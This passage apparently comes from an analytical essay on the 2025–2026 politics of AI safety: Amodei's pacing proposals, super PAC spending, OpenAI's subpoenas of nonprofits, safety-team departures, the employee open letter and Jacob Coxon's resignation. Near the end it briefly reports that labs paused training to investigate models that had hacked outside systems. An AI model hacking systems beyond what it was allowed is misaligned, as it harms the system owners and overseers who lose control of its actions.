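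Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection from outside the accelerationist camp. He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't want the industry to police itself. His argument supports giving that job to a government, which is roughly the position Amodei reached in November.

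Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would have an agency hold back a model that reached dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that pacing, together with the power to block training runs, comes close to "a license to train." Licensing is a classic means of regulatory capture, because companies that already have licenses have a strong incentive to make new ones hard to get.

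The plan reduces that danger in two ways. Its capability threshold exempts a small company until its model becomes dangerous, whereas a computing threshold would cover the company as soon as it used enough computing power. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, so an industry that captured the federal agency would still face state regulation.

Developers who release their models for anyone to download have more to fear. If a rule requires safeguards that users can't remove, these developers may be unable to comply, however much they spend. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's safety program would suppress such models and that only rich companies could afford the testing. Amodei says he wants to leave room for downloadable models and address their particular risks, but he can't have both a strict rule and a generous exemption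 for the same dangerous model. Some regulations that hurt Anthropic's competitors might still be justified, just as a ban on selling explosives by mail could be justified even if it helped shops that sell them in person.

Sacks objected to an approval agency of any kind. He called it "a DMV for AI," after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted long queues. Kahn replied that San Francisco's restaurants face plenty of regulation, and that big chains probably do find it easier to comply, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. However, AI companies could lose customers to Chinese competitors while waiting for approval, a risk that restaurants don't face.

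### The critics' money

Anthropic's defenders also point out that its critics have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz is a major investor in AI, and rules that slowed AI companies down could reduce the value of its holdings. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Brockman later told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans for a second $25 million gift, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

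The Leading the Future network started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and two linked super PACs put $4.8 million into a South Carolina Senate race that their candidate lost. Just over $20 million remained after the election.

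Some of the network's money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, says that more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group considers a violation of disclosure rules.

On the safety side, Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections. Anthropic therefore can't present itself as an outgunned public servant, though its critics can't claim to be neutral observers of its self-interest either.

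Andreessen's theory is useful, but it applies to opponents of regulation as well as supporters. In his account, sincere "Baptists" who support regulation give cover to "bootleggers" who profit from it. Sincere libertarians can likewise give cover to investors who profit from a lack of regulation. For example, someone who believes that free markets save lives might help an AI company avoid a test that it ought to take.

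### Whether activism caused the backlash

Activists did provoke some of the hostility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk of bombing data centers made it much easier for Andreessen to portray the whole movement as a violent cult. Demands for a halt may also make it harder for politicians to notice milder ones. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei published his September essay, which rejected halting development, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke against a moratorium on television. Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making their products safe.

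Moderate positions have done little to protect safety advocates from attack. Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, was asking for transparency when Sacks attacked him, and Sacks repeated the accusation even after Amodei issued a statement about how much Anthropic agreed with Trump. Bores, another target, was a legislator proposing a bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, including a group that supported SB 53.

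SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even Anthropic was ambivalent about it. That year, a rumor spread among venture capitalists that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called this a misrepresentation of the bill. Developers would have had to make certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury, so a founder would have risked prosecution only for knowingly lying, and only if the company was training a model above that cost threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

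The cryptocurrency industry gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the activists. Crypto companies faced no proposals as extreme as airstrikes, but they still spent heavily to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate them. AI's big donors have closely followed that model, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which counts more than $180 million in donations from both AI camps before the midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the two industries' super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

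Gavin Baker's version of the complaint is that Amodei's warnings turned the public against AI and its data centers. Amodei replied that the public's distrust was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that the industry hadn't yet delivered the benefits it had promised. Polling supports Amodei's view, at least on data centers. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life, and people can worry about noise and water without having heard of superintelligence.

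Activists probably made the backlash nastier, and they supplied quotations that critics still use. But the organized opposition to AI laws would most likely have formed without them, because the laws threatened the plans of very wealthy people. An insider who stays away from activists might therefore avoid being called a cultist, but she would still meet resistance once her proposal hurt someone's interests.

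## Whether the attacks isolate safety-minded staff

A safety-minded employee can be isolated in three ways. She may be afraid to say what she thinks, lose influence over what her company does, or lose allies outside it. Each can happen without the others. For example, a well-known scientist might speak freely but lose every argument about a launch date. A quiet engineer might get her safety tests approved but be afraid to call a friend at a nonprofit.

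The backlash could cause all three. An engineer whose industry uses "doomer" as an insult may keep her worries to herself so that colleagues don't think she belongs to a cult. Executives who want good relations with the White House may distance themselves from advocates, and then from staff who sound like them. Once a company treats a nonprofit as an enemy, an employee who has lunch with someone from that nonprofit can look disloyal.

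Attacks can also unite staff. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its AI. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." The dispute was about military AI rather than warnings of extinction, but government pressure on one lab clearly rallied staff at others. An employer under attack might also defend its safety staff, particularly if their caution helps sell its products.

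### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers had lost influence well before Sacks or anyone else in the White House attacked Anthropic. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's "superalignment" team studying how to control AI more capable than people, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By late August, at least eight more people had left, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers.

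The backlash had already begun by then, since Andreessen had published both of his essays, but Leike blamed his employer's priorities. A company that wants to ship products has its own reasons to overrule a safety team, so outside critics may not be the cause when safety staff lose an argument.

Leike's later career also suggests that a researcher who loses influence at one company can regain it at another. He moved to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same summer, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Researchers whom several labs want to hire can leave a company that ignores them, but the colleagues who stay may become more isolated.

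### OpenAI's subpoenas and Joshua Achiam

In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, claiming that it had strayed from its nonprofit mission. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal orders demanding documents or testimony) to outside advocacy groups that had criticized it. NBC News counted seven such groups, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena for the private communications of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, about SB 53 as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had in practice asked him for a list of everyone the group had spoken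 to about the company's restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

The request about former employees matters most for insiders because it could deprive them of outside allies more directly than any of the other attacks. An OpenAI researcher thinking of resigning and then telling a watchdog what she saw would now know that the company's lawyers may try to find out about the conversation. However, no current employee has publicly described cutting off contact with a nonprofit because of the subpoenas.

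Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI." He added that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying its critics while suing it, but that doesn't explain why it needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it and that it wouldn't hand anything over. Calvin said he had heard nothing more.

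The subpoenas frightened people outside the company. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X, saying that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas didn't "seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

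Achiam, a senior employee, feared that one mild criticism might end his career, but he posted it anyway. People who were more afraid, or easier to replace, may have said nothing.

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist," whose job was to study how the world would change in response to AI. Data Phoenix reported that the company called this a routine reorganization. Achiam had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

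There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished Achiam for his post criticizing the company. It gave him a new senior title four months after the post. When he left, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were also leaving, as the company prepared to sell shares. There is also no evidence that the post was unrelated to his new title or his departure.

Other safety staff at OpenAI may have lost influence that summer. The heads of safety systems and ethics left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that specialists in hacking, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model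 risks*, 2026). It is hard to judge from outside whether that arrangement gives them more or less power. The reports link the changes to the coming share sale and a reorganization, not to anything accelerationists or officials had said.

A safety leader whom Zeff didn't name described a growing split between OpenAI's research organization and its government affairs team. Researchers regularly published reports on the risks of AI while the policy staff lobbied against SB 53, arguing that federal rules would be more uniform. This account comes from one anonymous source, though Achiam's objection is consistent with it. If the source is right, a researcher at OpenAI might be free to publish alarming results but have no say in what the company told lawmakers about them.

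### The employees' letter

If the backlash had scared most insiders into silence, few of them would have signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. More than 1,100 did so at once, and the number had passed 1,300 by September. Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the results:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
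|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google's, even though the White House had spent much of the previous year attacking Anthropic. That suggests the attacks didn't silence people, although Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, so its share might have been even higher without the attacks. The low percentages don't show that everyone else was afraid, because the headcounts include people who would never sign a letter about AI research, and thezvi thought the organizers had concentrated on senior staff. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the list.

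Signing was also fairly safe. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked for tools that could slow AI development in the future, but didn't ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI engineer took little risk by signing it.

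Some of the comments signatories added are better evidence. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion." His colleague Micah Carroll said that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development." Both went well beyond the letter, under their own names. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, expected the letter to bother "my accelerationist followers" and promised to fight against a permanent pause. The prospect of a backlash led viemccoy to add an explanation, but viemccoy still signed.

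More than 1,000 people signed the mild July letter, but nobody knows how many would sign the much stronger statement discussed in a 2025 forum exchange. In that exchange, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that even 50 employees of AI companies would speak out. The statement would have had employees ask the world to shut down every lab, including their own, and say that they were only building AI because others were. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the July signatories he had talked to didn't even want a pause.

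The letter suggests that insiders still had allies outside the companies. Tyler Johnston praised the agreement among staff at rival companies, including OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him the year before. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger and objected to its opening promise of a "dramatically better future." Thezvi defended the vague language because it let people with different views sign. Wording that makes a statement safe for employees to sign can annoy the campaigners who most want them to speak, a strain that accelerationists didn't create.

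### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there for four months, after working at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

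Coxon left because of competition and the difficulty of monitoring new models, and did not say that Anthropic had silenced him. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. He also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pushing ahead.

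The responses of Coxon's colleagues are better evidence of whether staff are afraid to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

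All three contradicted the reassuring story a company would normally want to tell before selling shares to the public. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished them, and later that month Amodei called for the industry to slow down. So at least some of Anthropic's senior safety staff can speak bluntly, less than a year after Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. The same may not be true at OpenAI or Meta, or for a new hire at Anthropic.

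Staff can be free to speak without having influence. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training to investigate models that had hacked outside systems, partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. The pause was a real concession, although the incidents alone would have been reason enough for it. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after 350 of its employees warned that AI might develop too fast to control.

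Online attention is an even poorer measure of influence at work. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril," got about 1 million. All three made similar arguments. Lichtenberg suggests the audience had changed, because most Americans had turned against new data centers in February and March, months before Coxon resigned. He also points out that attention can lead to more attention, since people take a claim more seriously when they see it everywhere, whether or not it is true.

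The attention may still have won insiders some outside allies. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Insiders don't seem isolated when a conservative Republican and a democratic socialist are both repeating their warnings, but a senator's support doesn't necessarily help an engineer in a meeting about next month's release.

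Sacks wanted Anthropic's share sale stopped until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Daily Wire. Critics who use an insider's words against her employer in this way can also isolate her. If one researcher's honest post could delay a sale that would make her colleagues rich, some might resent her, and the company's lawyers might want stricter rules on posting.

An employer can also discourage staff from speaking openly even if it punishes no one. Suppose a few researchers at one lab say AI should eventually make major decisions for humanity, and executives at rival labs attack the idea. If the researchers' chief executive then disowns the idea to protect the company, colleagues with other unpopular opinions about AI might reasonably be more careful about where they share them.

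### What staff say about speaking freely

No published survey measures whether the backlash has made AI company staff less willing to speak or less influential. The large surveys of AI researchers cover how likely a catastrophe is, but not whether people feel able to talk about it at work.

The best available evidence comes from a few employees who volunteered their experiences. In the 2025 forum exchange, someone who worked at Anthropic and supported a global moratorium on AI progress said that expressing such views inside the company brought little social penalty, but didn't expect the same at other labs. A former OpenAI employee remembered being vaguely afraid to speak in public, even when losing the job wouldn't have mattered much. Looking back, this person often couldn't name anything concrete to be afraid of.

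The DeepMind researcher said that companies often want to approve podcast appearances and may not give permission again to someone who embarrasses them. The researcher worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The researcher thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety resignations at OpenAI and what people there perceived as an attempted coup against Altman.

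These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to join an argument about speaking out, so they don't establish how common the fear is. They do show that ordinary corporate caution and distrust left over from old disputes can isolate staff even without attacks from Andreessen or Sacks. The backlash could increase both the caution and the distrust. If hostile investors and officials are waiting for an embarrassing quotation, a communications department has more reason to refuse podcast requests.

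The public cases also overrepresent people who feel safe speaking, and collecting more public cases wouldn't fix that. Suppose 200 people at a company fear what it is building, and attacks on "doomers" frighten 180 of them into silence. The other 20 post freely and nothing happens to them, so to an outsider the company looks like a place where anyone can speak. Those 20 are most likely to be people like Hubinger and Leike, who are senior and could easily find another job, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer is more likely to stay silent.
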